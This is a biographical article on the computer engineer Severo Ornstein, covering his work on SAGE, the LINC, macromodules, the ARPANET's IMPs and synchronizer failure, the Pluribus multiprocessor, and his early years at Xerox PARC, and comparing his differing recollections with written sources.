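# The career of Severo Ornstein, from Lincoln Laboratory to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

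## Air defense, the LINC and macromodules, 1955 to 1967

Severo Ornstein (born 1930) is an American computer engineer. Between 1955 and 1983 he worked on the SAGE air-defense system and the LINC, a small laboratory computer that some regard as the first personal computer. In the same period he worked on the packet switches of the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and on the Dorado, a powerful personal computer at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. In 1981 he began the discussion that became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which warned against relying on computers in nuclear war. The military funded much of his early work, and he later drew on that work when he argued about which decisions computers should not make.

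Most of the evidence for Ornstein's early career is his own memory, recorded in O'Neill (1990), *An Interview with Severo Ornstein*, in his memoir, Ornstein (2002), *Computing in the Middle Ages*, and, when he was 85, in Damer and Weber (2015), *Oral History of Severo Ornstein*. The three accounts agree in outline but differ on several details. He is also modest in them. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Ornstein, Severo oral history* (2015) ranks him among the leading hardware designers of his generation, but he told Damer and Weber that he was no real innovator, only good at recognizing someone else's rock as the right one and helping to push it uphill.

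### Programs on paper

Ornstein chose Harvard because it had a mountaineering club, and he took his degree in geology. After brief graduate study, he looked for oil with Gulf's seismic crews in New Mexico and Oklahoma. By the fall of 1954 he was at Gulf's research laboratory in Pittsburgh, matching seismic records by eye and wondering whether a machine could do it. He noticed a climbing rope in the back of a parked car and through it met the owner, Howard Briscoe, another geologist. Briscoe had programmed Whirlwind, MIT's pioneering computer, which was then the fastest in the world.

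Briscoe lent Ornstein a book about EDSAC, an early English computer, and Ornstein began deciphering its "bootstrap", the short program that loads all the others. Memory was so scarce that the bootstrap overwrote its own instructions as it ran, so a reader had to write out the changed program at each stage. Ornstein next worked through the exercises in the Whirlwind manual on paper, hundreds of miles from the computer. Briscoe then told him that most of Whirlwind's instructions were conveniences, because a handful of basic ones could reproduce the rest. Ornstein confirmed this by building one or two of the complicated instructions from the basic ones.

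That was enough to make him employable. Briscoe left for Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran for the Air Force outside Boston, and Ornstein followed in the summer of 1955. The entrance test had logic puzzles and a question about automatic traffic lights for a city, but no programming problems, because hardly any applicant had ever written a program.

### SAGE and crosstelling

Lincoln's main business was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Large computers were to use radar reports to track aircraft, help to assign weapons and guide interceptors. The system was called semi-automatic because Air Force crews at display consoles would point at targets with light guns and make the decisions. IBM and Lincoln had built a prototype computer, the XD-1, but it had no operational program. Ornstein remembered the eventual program as about 100,000 instructions long, and many people doubted that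 a program that size could work.

The planners had divided the country into sectors and then into subsectors, each with its own computer in a "direction center". Aircraft ignore such boundaries, so each center needed a way of handing its tracks to the next. In the older manual system operators had done this by telephone, and they called it crosstelling. The computers had to do the same job in steps:

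1. The first center's computer builds up a track of an aircraft from successive radar reports.
2. As the aircraft nears the boundary, that computer sends its neighbor what it needs to continue the track. At the least this means where the aircraft is, where it is heading, and whether it is friendly or hostile.
3. The second computer takes over the tracking.
4. If interceptors are involved, control of them has to pass across as well.

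All this went over telephone lines carrying about 1,000 bits a second in each direction. If a report on one aircraft took 100 bits, for example, a line could carry about ten reports a second each way. Ornstein thought this capacity was enormous, and learning of it eased his worry about the assignment.

Lincoln had enrolled Ornstein in a programming course, but found that he already knew the material and pulled him out to write the crosstelling specification, though he knew nothing about air defense. The Air Force officers who reviewed his drafts knew air defense but not computers, so they and Ornstein taught each other. His accounts conflict on who then wrote the program. He told O'Neill that he designed pieces of the system and eventually wrote code too. In 2002 he said that a programmer from the Systems Development Corporation, a partner in SAGE, coded crosstelling, and in 2015 he again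 said that another programmer took it over. The later version is more specific, and the earlier remark may refer to his experiments on the XD-1 with tracking aircraft through noisy radar data. Those experiments led him to believe that SAGE would have failed utterly against an enemy who jammed its radars.

In 1957 MIT began to move its air-defense work, including Ornstein's whole group, into a new corporation, MITRE. He and one colleague refused to go, although his supervisor, Charles Zraket, who later became president of MITRE, tried to persuade him. In 1990 Ornstein told O'Neill that the two of them were more interested in research than in building an air-defense system, and that he had refused partly out of his usual rebelliousness. His memoir also cites the preference for research, but adds that he was beginning to have doubts about the military's place in society and about a large standing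 establishment in permanent fear of the Soviets. In 2015 he said more pointedly that they had not wanted to become "civilian employees of the Air Force".

Ornstein had already helped to found CPSR when he gave the first of these accounts, so he had no reason to hide a political motive. But O'Neill was interviewing him about the history of military research funding, and Ornstein may have given only the short answer. His conduct at the time suggests that the doubts were real but weak. He stayed at a laboratory that depended on Air Force money, and his next projects concerned missiles and submarines.

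### The TX-2 and the turn to hardware

Those projects came from Frank Heart, who ran a small Lincoln group specializing in computers that had to keep pace with outside events. One experiment tested whether a missile re-entering the atmosphere leaves a wake that radar can detect. Crews at Wallops Island, Virginia, launched rockets and fired the last stage back down, while a computer stored the radar's path so that the antenna could retrace it. Ornstein wrote the program that plotted that path. He traced wiggles in the plots, which had looked like a programming error, to badly adjusted steering motors that made the antenna jitter. He also visited Cape Canaveral with Heart, where he heard about a failed launch that later influenced his views on automated defense.

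Ornstein most wanted to join the group working on the TX-2, an experimental transistor computer. Its chief designer was Wesley Clark, whom he had heard lecture in Pittsburgh on simulating nerve cells. Ornstein joined the group when a place opened.

The TX-2 group used its computer in a way that was new to Ornstein. On Lincoln's IBM machines, a programmer handed over a deck of punched cards, waited for an operator to run it, and collected a printout. A mistake that took a minute to spot could delay the work by a day. Clark let each TX-2 user have the entire machine, often for hours, with a screen about ten inches square and a light pen for pointing at it. Ivan Sutherland, then a graduate student, wrote Sketchpad on the TX-2, the first serious demonstration of interactive drawing on a computer.

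Until then, Ornstein had only written programs. His first job for Clark was to make the TX-2 simulate the FX-1, a computer Lincoln planned to build to test a faster kind of memory. To simulate every instruction, he had to learn the FX-1's logic in detail, and two colleagues spent several days at a blackboard teaching him. Next, he and Chi Sun Lin connected an IBM tape drive to the TX-2. Lin built as little circuitry as he could and left the rest to Ornstein's program, which started and stopped the tape, timed the gaps and delivered data at the right rate. To check the result, they dipped the tape in fine iron filings and looked at the magnetized bits through a magnifying glass.

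### The quarrel over time-sharing

Around 1960 nearly everyone in university computing agreed that handing card decks to operators was a miserable way to work, and most thought the remedy was time-sharing. A person at a keyboard spends most of the time thinking, which leaves an expensive computer idle. A time-sharing computer switches rapidly among many users at remote terminals, so each can feel that they have it to themselves. John McCarthy described the idea in an MIT memo in January 1959, and two working systems followed in the summer of 1962.

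Clark was almost alone on a 1961 MIT planning committee in opposing shared computers. He expected electronics to become so cheap that there would be no reason to share, and once told a seminar that people would someday paint computers onto any handy surface. He also objected that terminals relied on telephone lines too slow for a live display. The LINC's screen, for instance, had a grid of 256 by 256 points, or 65,536 in all. At one bit per point, a line as fast as SAGE's would have needed more than a minute to send a full picture. Users also had to wait their turn, so a shared computer was useless for recording from a living animal.

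Ornstein called this a religious war and took Clark's side, but he acknowledged much of what the other side had achieved. Programmers on the big shared machines developed virtual memory (which lets a program outgrow main memory by using disk space), ways to run several programs at once, and many of their best tools. The small computers of the day were too weak for any of these. Clark was right about cost, but personal computers later adopted many of the techniques his opponents had developed.

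### The LINC

Clark needed a working example, and brain research gave him a use for it. A nerve's response to a flash or a click is much smaller than the background electrical noise. If an experimenter repeats the stimulus *N* times and adds up the recordings, the response grows in proportion to *N*, while random noise grows only as the square root of *N*, so a hundred repetitions make the response ten times larger relative to the noise. Clark had already built a special-purpose machine that did little besides this averaging. A general-purpose computer could average recordings in one experiment and do something different in the next, and it could show the result while the electrodes were still in place.

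In the spring of 1961 Clark worked at home for several weeks and returned with notebooks describing a small computer. Ornstein and Mary Allen Wilkes, a philosophy graduate new to the group, wrote trial programs to see how it felt to use. Clark changed the design in response, and they started again. The team demonstrated a working prototype in March 1962.

Four boxes sat on a desk, joined by cables to a cabinet the size of a refrigerator:

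- a control panel of lights and switches, on which the user could slow the machine down or step it through a program one instruction at a time;
- a screen of about three by five inches, with knobs whose settings a program could read as numbers;
- a panel of sockets for laboratory equipment, including analog inputs that turned a varying voltage into a series of numbers;
- a pair of small magnetic tape drives.

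One experimenter used the knobs and screen together to separate a signal that was a sum of several decaying exponentials, such as *Ae^(−at) + Be^(−bt)*. Late in the recording, only the slowest-decaying component was left, and its logarithm was a straight line. The experimenter turned the knobs until a line on the screen matched that part of the curve, had the program subtract the component, and repeated this on the remainder.

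Ornstein worked mainly on the tapes. Unlike IBM's tapes, which had no fixed locations, Clark's carried permanent timing marks and numbered blocks, so a program could find one block and rewrite it without disturbing the others. Ornstein designed the logic for laying down these marks and for moving, reading and writing the tape. The reels were small enough for users to carry their work home in a pocket. Tom Stockebrand, who built the drives with Charles Molnar, later took the design to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold it for years as DECtape.

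Ornstein credited Clark with the design of the machine as a whole and called himself and Wilkes "mere hangers-on". Other accounts mostly agree. Bell and McNamara credit Clark and Molnar in *The PDP-8 and Other 12-Bit Computers*, and add that Seymour Cray's CDC 160 influenced them. Clark and Molnar published the description of the machine, *The LINC* (1964), under their two names. Dick Clayton, introducing Clark at the *Wes Clark Lecture* (1981), singled out Molnar for the engineering and Wilkes for the software. Ornstein was responsible for a difficult subsystem and learned on the job from Clark, who once told him that "you've got to be right for the right reasons" after looking over a circuit that worked for a reason Ornstein had misunderstood.

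Whether the LINC was the first personal computer depends on the definition. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing quoted in *The LINC @ 45* (Ornstein and Damer, 2008), conceded that smaller single-user machines came earlier. He still called the LINC the first because it combined a display, a keyboard and other devices at a price of about $20,000.

### Doctors with soldering irons

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) saw the prototype detect a signal from a cat's brain and offered to pay for more machines. Lincoln's managers declined the money. Ornstein usually attributed the refusal to the NIH's lower overhead payments, though he admitted to Damer and Weber that he did not know whether the problem was overhead or bookkeeping. Clark resigned, announcing that LINC stood for Laboratory Instrument Computer, not for Lincoln as everyone had assumed. Most of the group went with him, and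 in January 1963 they moved into rooms above a health-food store near MIT.

There they redesigned the LINC and prepared about twenty for medical laboratories around the country. *Programming the LINC* (Wilkes and Clark, 1969) acknowledges support from the NIH and NASA. No repair service existed, so the group supplied the computers as kits. In the summer of 1963 the researchers came in two waves, many with a technician, and each wave had a month to learn programming and to assemble and debug its machines. Ornstein told O'Neill that this happened in St. Louis, but his two later accounts place it in Cambridge. The later accounts must be right, because the group did not reach St. Louis until the following year.

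The NIH had agreed to fund a large center for biomedical computing at MIT, with about $5 million for the first year and $27 million promised over the next five, according to Ornstein. With that much money involved, MIT's professors expected to run the center. Clark's LINC group, none of whom held a serious faculty post, wanted to keep control of what they had started. The provost, Charles Townes, sided with the professors. George Pake, the provost of Washington University in St. Louis, then told the NIH that he would hire the whole group whether or not the NIH grant came through. In the summer of 1964 the group moved for the second time, to St. Louis.

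The medical program continued. At the *Convocation on the Mississippi* (1965), every participating laboratory reported on its work except one from Johns Hopkins, whose speakers were delayed by the weather. Ornstein traveled among the laboratories as a consultant. At Washington University he helped the neurosurgeon Sidney Goldring, who placed electrodes on patients' exposed brains, in some cases while the patients were awake. Goldring used a LINC to find which areas responded to light, sound or touch so that he could avoid damaging them. According to Ornstein, Goldring came in one morning dismayed that the research he had expected to take ten years would now take one year.

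That is a remembered remark about a forecast, and Ornstein's larger claim, that the LINC changed the pace of biological research forever, needs more evidence. The evidence that people used the machine is firmer. Wilkes (1969), in *Bibliography of LINC-Related Publications*, listed 184 references, and Ornstein and Damer say nearly a hundred LINCs were built for medical research. DEC then merged the design into its own small computers and sold more than a thousand of the last version, the PDP-12.

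### Macromodules

In St. Louis the group needed a new project. Clark proposed building blocks, which he called macromodules, that anyone could plug together into a computer or special-purpose machine of any size without knowing electronics. Nobody yet knew how to make one, and Clark was too worn out and depressed by the break with MIT to lead. Ornstein and Mishell Stucki, a colleague from the LINC project, began on their own.

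The designers soon gave up the clock. In most computers, a central clock ticks at a fixed rate, and every part changes state on the tick. This works only if the time between ticks, *T*, is longer than the time *d* that the slowest signal needs to arrive. Adding units and wires makes *d* larger. The designers had promised that a machine's size would not matter, but whatever *T* they chose, somebody could build a machine large enough for *d* to exceed it.

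A macromodule system times itself. Some cables carry data, and others carry control signals that start an operation or report its completion. In a small machine built from these modules to add a list of numbers, a start signal reaches the memory unit, which fetches the first number. When the number is steady on the data cable, the memory unit sends a completion signal, which starts the adder. When the adder finishes, it triggers the register that stores the running total. The register triggers a counter, and a decision unit then either signals the memory to fetch the next number or stops the machine. Each step begins only when its data are ready, so a machine with a slower memory runs more slowly but still gets the right answer.

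Ornstein counted this among the most inventive work of his life. He and Stucki argued at a chalkboard, photographed each day's design with a Polaroid camera, and usually tore it up the next morning. Clark once listened to them and remarked that they had reinvented ILLIAC III, an earlier machine without a clock. In 1990 and 2002 Ornstein described the invention as joint, but in 2015 he specified that Stucki had worked out the signaling scheme, which was the central part. The later account deserves some weight because it reduces Ornstein's own share of the credit.

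Part of the money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), whose computing office Ivan Sutherland now directed. Ornstein recalled that Sutherland, visiting with his deputy, Robert Taylor, heard the blocks described, took a blank sheet of paper and within minutes sketched a small but complete computer made of them. He recorded the verdict as "By Golly, fellas, I think you've done it!" Ornstein told the story in nearly the same words in all three accounts, but he also told Damer and Weber that Sutherland does not remember it. If it happened as he said, the sketch showed on paper that the blocks were sufficient to make a computer. Later, after a trip Ornstein made to Chile in 1966, the first prototypes showed evidence of working when they ran a simple sequence of operations in the laboratory.

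Molnar, Ornstein and Antharvedi Anné then connected macromodules to a LINC to model how a nerve cell fires in response to different patterns of input. The LINC made the system flexible, and the macromodules sped up the most frequently repeated steps. Connecting a self-timed system to anything with its own timing exposed a rare fault called synchronizer failure, which Ornstein later encountered again in the ARPANET. Macromodules had no commercial future because integrated circuits soon made whole computers cheaper than a box of modules. Molnar and Sutherland both later returned to designing without a clock.

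Ornstein had promised Clark three years in St. Louis, whose climate he hated. By the end of that time he was joining a daily silent vigil on campus against the Vietnam War. Sutherland, then at Harvard, offered him a job working on computers and music. Ornstein turned it down, for reasons he could never quite reconstruct, and in the fall of 1967 returned to Massachusetts to work for Frank Heart at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman.

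## Building the ARPANET's packet switches at BBN, 1967 to 1976

Three MIT professors of acoustics had founded Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) in the 1940s, and by 1967 the firm had branched out into computers. Ornstein found no work that suited him in his first months there. He tried to design a machine that would directly run Logo, a programming language for children, but came to doubt that computers could revolutionize education. He then moved to a division developing a time-sharing system. After his years with Clark, he felt that he had settled among "disciples of the wrong religion". He was also teaching computer design at Harvard.

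In 1968 Ornstein was talking with Frank Heart about his discouragement when Heart pushed a document across the desk, ARPA's request for bids to build a network of computers. Ornstein took it home and then told Heart that they could certainly build the network, but that he couldn't see why anyone would want it. He gave the same account to O'Neill in 1990 and in his memoir. ARPA wanted its researchers to share programs, results and computers, and Ornstein doubted that they would, because the sites' machines and interests differed so much. ARPA had not asked for email, which later became the network's most widespread use. He changed his mind gradually, as messages over the network became part of his own life.

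### What an IMP did with a message

*The Interface Message Processor for the ARPA Computer Network* (Heart, Kahn and colleagues, 1970) described the design while the first machines were going into service. Ornstein was one of its five authors, so the paper is not independent of him, but it was written much earlier than his recollections. ARPA planned to connect ten research centers at first, over leased lines carrying 50,000 bits a second, fifty times the capacity of SAGE's crosstelling lines. Setting up a dedicated path, as for an ordinary telephone call, took seconds, which was too long for the short bursts that computers exchange. ARPA therefore wanted each message to carry an address and to travel from site to site, with each site keeping a copy until the next had safely received it.

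In ARPA's first plan, the sites' own computers, called hosts, would have done this work. Wesley Clark suggested giving it to a small separate computer at each site, the Interface Message Processor or IMP. Living Internet's *IMP*, an online history, places his suggestion at a meeting in Ann Arbor in April 1967. Each host then needed a connection only to its IMP, and not to every other make of computer on the network. A message traveled as follows:

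1. The host passes its IMP a message of up to 8,095 bits. The first 32 bits give the destination and the number of a "link", which identifies one sequence of messages between two hosts.
2. The IMP cuts the message into packets of at most about 1,000 bits and puts a header on each. A full packet takes about a fiftieth of a second to send.
3. The IMP chooses a line for each packet. It adds its own estimate of the delay to each neighboring IMP to that neighbor's estimate of the delay from there to the destination, and picks the smallest total.
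4. The next IMP uses 24 check bits to test the packet for errors. If the packet is sound and there is room to store it, the IMP returns an acknowledgment and the sender discards its copy. If no acknowledgment comes, the sender transmits the packet again.
5. The last IMP reassembles the message, delivers it to its host, and returns a signal called "Ready for Next Message". Until this signal arrives, the first IMP accepts no further message on that link.

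In step 3, for example, one neighbor might be 20 milliseconds away and estimate another 50 to the destination, while a second is 40 away and estimates another 10. The IMP sends the packet to the second, because the total is 50 milliseconds instead of 70. Neighbors keep exchanging these estimates, so traffic moves around a broken line even though no IMP has a map of the network. An IMP treats a line as dead after about 2.5 seconds without a reply, and does not use it again until the other end has answered thirty test packets in a row. The waiting in step 5 keeps messages in order and stops a host from sending them faster than the destination can handle.

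### The proposal and the host interface

BBN was small, and Ornstein expected it to compete with large defense contractors. He and Heart also knew Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, from Lincoln Laboratory, and thought that Roberts would be wary of seeming to favor friends. They concluded that their proposal had to be clearly the best. According to Ornstein, the team had designed all the special hardware and written the part of the program where speed mattered most by the time it finished the proposal, *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network*. He believed that BBN had never spent so much on a bid, and its managers, who gave the bid little chance, were appalled. When BBN won, Senator Edward Kennedy sent a telegram congratulating it on the contract for the "Interfaith Message Processor".

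According to *The ARPANET IMP Program Retrospective and Resurrection* (2013), the main members of the proposal team were Heart, who led it; Robert Kahn, who knew the theory of packet switching; Ornstein, who handled hardware; and David Walden, who handled software. Will Crowther, a more senior programmer, joined shortly before the deadline. In 1990 Ornstein called Walden a minor figure at the outset and could not remember him being there. He corrected this in his memoir, which lists Walden as part of the software team from the start.

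Ornstein designed the hardware that connected an IMP to its host and to the telephone lines. He told O'Neill that he did 90 percent of the design while writing the proposal and only had to fill in the individual circuits afterward. He worked on it with Kahn, often until three or four in the morning at Ornstein's house. Kahn, who had come from Bell Labs and wanted to learn how hardware worked, designed the error-checking scheme. He also wanted to study the network by watching simulated traffic on a screen, which Ornstein and the programmers thought naive. Ornstein acknowledged this friction but remembered no serious disagreement among the people building the machine.

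The host interface, later known as 1822 and a standard for many years, had to suit computers of many makes. Ornstein's team divided it into a half that was identical in every IMP and a half specific to the host. Data crossed one bit at a time, so the interface needed fewer wires and worked regardless of how many bits a host handled at once. For each bit, the receiver signaled that it was ready, and the sender then signaled that the bit was there. The slower side set the pace, so neither had to be designed for the other's speed. Macromodules had worked on the same principle. The IMP also inserted a pause of 10 millionths of a second between bits, which limited the rate to 100,000 bits a second.

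Ornstein attributed much of the project's success to "the good sense to limit ambitions". As an example, he told O'Neill about a limit of 63 hosts, which the team knew would someday force a major rewrite of the program. Heart and colleagues give 63 as the number of outgoing links a site could have at one time, so he may have confused two limits. Their paper supports his larger point. The programmers gave every packet the same amount of storage and, for speed and simplicity, did not try to recover the unused part when a packet was short. The whole operating program used about 6,000 words of memory.

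Ornstein's dealings with Roberts and Heart were informal. Roberts questioned the design closely and argued over the points he thought crucial, and each side sometimes persuaded the other. Heart was more formal with ARPA. Before one visit to ARPA, he had Ornstein ask Crowther not to wear sneakers. Crowther replied that people in Washington had already seen them, and he wore them anyway. Heart later wanted Ornstein as his deputy, but Ornstein refused because he preferred to "stay with the bits".

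### Honeywell's machines

The team built the IMP around the Honeywell 516, a small computer that handled input and output well. Heart and colleagues wrote that they wanted a machine that had "already been proven in the field", and Ornstein likewise told O'Neill that they had expected a mature product. The team bought a ruggedized version, which added about 10 percent to the hardware cost, because one broken IMP could disrupt the network.

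BBN gave Honeywell detailed drawings of the interfaces, which a Honeywell engineer was to translate into the company's own circuit modules. Ornstein spent weeks explaining the drawings and found one mistake after another in the results. With the deadline approaching, BBN accepted a first machine it knew it would have to rework. Ornstein sent back corrections, and Honeywell made about three quarters of them. "Mostly they sent us cabbages instead of computers," he told O'Neill. BBN then insisted that Honeywell run test programs at its plant while BBN's people watched. When a machine they had rejected arrived by truck the next day, Ornstein sent the truck back from the loading dock as Heart looked on in disbelief. Honeywell got the machines right at about the fourth or fifth. This account gives only one side of the quarrel, in which Ornstein admitted to shouting and pounding on the table.

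Ornstein had help from about half a dozen of his best Harvard students, whom BBN hired over a couple of years, beginning with Ben Barker. Barker repaired the first machines with him. After the first installations, Ornstein went to Europe for a month and left Barker, not long out of school, in charge of the hardware.

The first IMP went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1969. Heart wanted somebody to ride with it in the cargo plane. Ornstein said in 1990 that people had ridden with the first few machines, but he wrote in 2002 that the carrier refused and that colleagues only watched the IMP being loaded and unloaded. He believed that it started by itself when they plugged it in, and credited a "watchdog timer". Heart and colleagues describe a watchdog that took over if the program stopped signaling it for about a minute, and that could fetch a fresh copy of the program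 from a neighboring IMP. They also describe a separate circuit that restarted the machine whenever power returned, which more likely explains what happened at UCLA. By the end of 1969 four sites had IMPs, as the contract required.

### The computer that stopped every few days

Before that first delivery, the 516 developed a fault that the team nearly failed to solve. The machine would run the IMP program perfectly for three or four days and then stop, in a different state each time. Ornstein or Barker, or both, remembered a problem that Ornstein had met in St. Louis and described to his Harvard class.

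A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit by settling into one of two stable states. A clocked computer uses one to take in a signal from outside, such as a notice that data has arrived on a telephone line. The signal can arrive at any moment, but the computer's parts act only on the ticks of a clock. If they all read the signal directly and it changed during a tick, some would register the change and others would not. Designers therefore had a single flip-flop, called a synchronizer, sample the signal on one tick, and the other parts read the flip-flop on the next.

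This works only if the flip-flop has settled by the next tick. When the signal changes at almost exactly the moment of sampling, the flip-flop receives only part of the push it needs and can stall between on and off. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a miniature-golf ball stopped on top of a hump. The slightest disturbance will send it down one side, but nobody can predict which. If the flip-flop is still unsettled at the next tick, different parts of the computer may act on different values.

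Other owners of the 516 had not reported the problem. Most of them did not run their machines around the clock for months, and BBN's fast interfaces interrupted the computer far more often than ordinary equipment did. Barker studied the circuit diagrams and suspected the section that handled requests from outside devices. He built hardware that bombarded this section with requests, and the machine stopped almost at once. The team then turned down the lights and watched an oscilloscope, where they could just see an occasional faint trace of faulty operation among the bright traces of correct operation. Honeywell's people were skeptical until the 516's original designer came to BBN, looked at the screen and agreed.

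The mathematics shows why the fault was so rare and why it responded to Barker's hardware. In a stalled flip-flop, two amplifiers drive each other, so a small voltage difference *V₀* between them grows with time *t* as *V₀e^(t/τ)*, where the time constant *τ* depends on the circuit. The flip-flop takes a time *τ* ln(*V₁/V₀*) to reach a clear on or off at some voltage *V₁*. This time has no upper limit because *V₀* can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed wait is completely safe. The chance that a stalled flip-flop is still stalled after a wait of *S* is *e^(−S/τ)*.

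To find how often stalls begin, let *f* be the number of clock ticks per second, *r* the number of times per second that the outside signal changes, and *w* the width of the brief window around each tick in which a change can cause a stall. Stalls then begin *w × f × r* times a second on average. Multiplying this by the chance that a stall outlasts the wait gives the failure rate, and inverting the result gives the mean time between failures:

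*MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (w × f × r)*

The average time between failures is inversely proportional to the rate of requests, *r*. If Barker's device had made requests a thousand times as often, for example, a failure that normally came every four days would have come about every six minutes.

The wait, *S*, is in the exponent, so it has a far greater effect. Waiting ten more time constants multiplies the time between failures by *e^10*, or about 22,000. In one of Ginosar's examples, a modern chip at low voltage and high temperature stalls 200 times a second, and a clock cycle lasts ten time constants. If the chip waits one cycle, the formula gives a failure about every two minutes. Waiting two cycles increases that to about a month, and waiting three increases it to more than a thousand years.

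Ornstein credited Barker with the fix for the 516 and called it trivial, but did not record how it changed the circuit. He wrote that the fix could not eliminate the fault, but made it so rare that the time between failures was "measured in hundreds of years rather than hours". A small change could plausibly have done this, since ten extra time constants would have lengthened the time between failures from four days to about 240 years.

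### Persuading other engineers

The St. Louis group had come upon the effect in late 1965, while working on macromodules. Clark remembered Ornstein pressing the question of what would happen if two signals arrived simultaneously. Thomas Chaney, an engineer in the laboratory, built equipment sensitive enough to detect flip-flops stalling. Others had already studied the problem. Ginosar dates the first mathematical analysis to 1952, and a 1963 textbook had a four-page section on it that nobody pointed out to the St. Louis group until 1971.

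Chaney, Charles Molnar and their colleagues struggled to persuade anyone else. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), the group's own history of the affair, published by Washington University's Computer Systems Laboratory, records that most people either disbelieved them or thought the problem interesting but of no practical effect. Journals rejected at least two papers on the subject, one from the laboratory, as lacking general interest. An editor who accepted a short note by another engineer, Ivor Catt, told Catt he was quite sure the problem did not exist. Some skeptics, including computer scientists at MIT, offered circuits that were supposedly free of it. Chaney and Warren Littlefield, another member of the laboratory, spent much of a year examining such designs, which they privately called perpetual motion machines, and found that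 each inventor had only moved the fault somewhere else.

Photographs helped to change opinion. In December 1971 the group showed ARPA's contractors pictures of misbehaving flip-flops, which led to a workshop in St. Louis the following April. Participants there reported synchronizer trouble in the IMP, the Honeywell 516 and two DEC computers. These reports confirm that the fault Ornstein described was known at the time, although those about the IMP presumably came from his own team. Chaney and Molnar (1973), in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits*, then published photographs of some flip-flops hovering between on and off and others swinging back and forth before settling. They warned that the effect might explain some computer crashes that nobody had been able to trace. Ginosar counts theirs as the first published experimental report. Resistance continued for years, and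 Boriani (2013), in *About metastability*, quotes Chaney still arguing in October 1979 that journals should refuse papers that denied the effect without supporting theory or experiment.

### The Pluribus

By the early 1970s, the network would clearly need a faster IMP to handle more traffic than the original could. Heart asked whether the team could make a powerful computer by combining several small ones. Ornstein led the design of the Pluribus, BBN's multiprocessor IMP.

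ILLIAC IV, the best-known parallel computer of the time, had many processors performing the same operation in step on different data. BBN's team wanted each processor to work independently. They divided the IMP's program into tasks that any processor could perform, and each processor took up whichever task needed doing next. The machine ran faster with more processors, and if one failed it kept running at a lower speed. This required the processors to share a main memory. Most manufacturers sealed off the connection between processor and memory to keep it fast, but Lockheed's new SUE computer left it accessible, so the team chose the SUE and designed couplers to join several together. The SUE did not meet its specifications, and BBN had to help redesign two of its integrated circuits.

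Reliability soon became as important a goal as speed. The processors tested one another, and a working processor could reload another's program. But a faulty processor might "repair" a working one with its own damaged program or cut it off from the machine, so the designers required a vote before the system could remove a part. The processors also detected newly connected machines and put them to work.

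The team invited visitors to try to break the Pluribus by pulling out circuit cards or throwing switches, one at a time. According to Ornstein, one man cut the power to a whole rack, which shut down several processors, and the system kept running on the duplicates in the other racks. The man then flicked the switches of one rack after another on and off as fast as he could. The machine paused for a few seconds and resumed. This is a designer's account of a demonstration, not a measured record of service, but it shows that the team wanted no single failure short of a total loss of power to interrupt the work for more than a moment.

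A group at Carnegie Mellon University was building another multiprocessor, C.mmp, for time-sharing, and thought BBN's approach too specialized. The IMP's programmers could divide their one program into tasks in advance, but nobody could do that for whatever program a time-sharing user might run. Ornstein answered that the IMP had a harder deadline, because a slow time-sharing system annoyed its users, whereas an IMP that fell behind its traffic failed completely. He also conceded to O'Neill that the Pluribus lacked the simplicity of the first IMP and that, in the early days, only Crowther understood the Pluribus code.

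### China, and the end at BBN

A trip to China interrupted the design in 1972. Ornstein had proposed it to colleagues in May 1971, when the United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing. He recruited the eminent American computer scientist Alan Perlis and used his name to persuade others. He then delivered a formal request to the Chinese embassy in Ottawa. An invitation for six arrived in April 1972, and Ornstein led the group, which included Perlis, Clark and Herbert Simon, on a three-week visit to Canton, Shanghai and Beijing. He described it as the first American scientific delegation to China in a generation. The computers the visitors saw in Shanghai were several years behind American ones, and the factories made almost every part themselves, often by hand. Laura Gould, a computer science teacher whom he had met earlier that year and later married, was waiting for him in Hong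 Kong. She moved to Boston with him and joined BBN's research on speech understanding.

By the mid-1970s Ornstein was growing unhappy at BBN. ARPA had handed the network over to the Defense Communications Agency, which wanted a working service rather than research. BBN was taking on more military systems, some of them classified, and he wanted nothing to do with classified work. He took more than a year to decide, and in early 1976 he and Gould left for Xerox's research center in Palo Alto.

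## Printers, the Dorado and music software at Xerox PARC, 1976 to 1983

Xerox had hired George Pake, the provost who had brought Clark's group to St. Louis, to set up its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Ornstein joined the Computer Science Laboratory there, and Gould joined a neighboring laboratory where Alan Kay worked. Every researcher had their own computer, an Alto, and someone wheeled Ornstein's into his office on his first day.

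Charles Thacker and Ed McCreight had designed the Alto in 1973. Thacker set aside a large part of its main memory to hold one bit for every dot on the screen, so a program could draw anything by changing those bits. Memory was barely cheap enough for this, but Thacker expected its price to fall quickly. Users pointed at the screen with a mouse, and a local network, the Ethernet, connected the Altos to shared printers and file storage. Ornstein considered the Alto a descendant of the LINC. Unlike the time-sharing enthusiasts he had worked with at BBN, the people at PARC had a "religion" he could share.

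Jerry Elkind, who had been Ornstein's boss for a time at BBN, ran the laboratory at first. Ornstein told O'Neill that he and several others suggested the group would be happier under Elkind's associate, Robert Taylor, the former ARPA official who had once visited the macromodule project. Taylor got the job. He was not an engineer, but he hired the brightest researchers he could find, kept his door open and seldom interfered. He set no working hours, worried more about exhaustion than idleness, and often told people they looked tired and should go home. At a weekly meeting called Dealer, researchers presented their work and their colleagues attacked it. A shout of "Bullshit!" from the back of the room once undid a visiting speaker. Still, Taylor expected everyone to work in the same general direction.

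### The Dover printer

A laser printer's beam draws the page on a copier's drum in fine parallel lines of dots. PARC's first laser printing system filled a room. Gary Starkweather then fitted a laser into a standard Xerox copier, while Butler Lampson and Bob Sproull worked out how much of the special circuitry they could replace with programs on an Alto. Ornstein's first job was to design the circuits that were still needed.

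Sproull was about to leave for India, so he explained the whole scheme in one day, drawing on a whiteboard as he talked. Ornstein barely kept up and planned to study the board afterward. The next morning he found a workman screwing it to the wall in a new position. Much of the drawing had rubbed off on the man's overalls, and Ornstein spent a week reconstructing what was missing.

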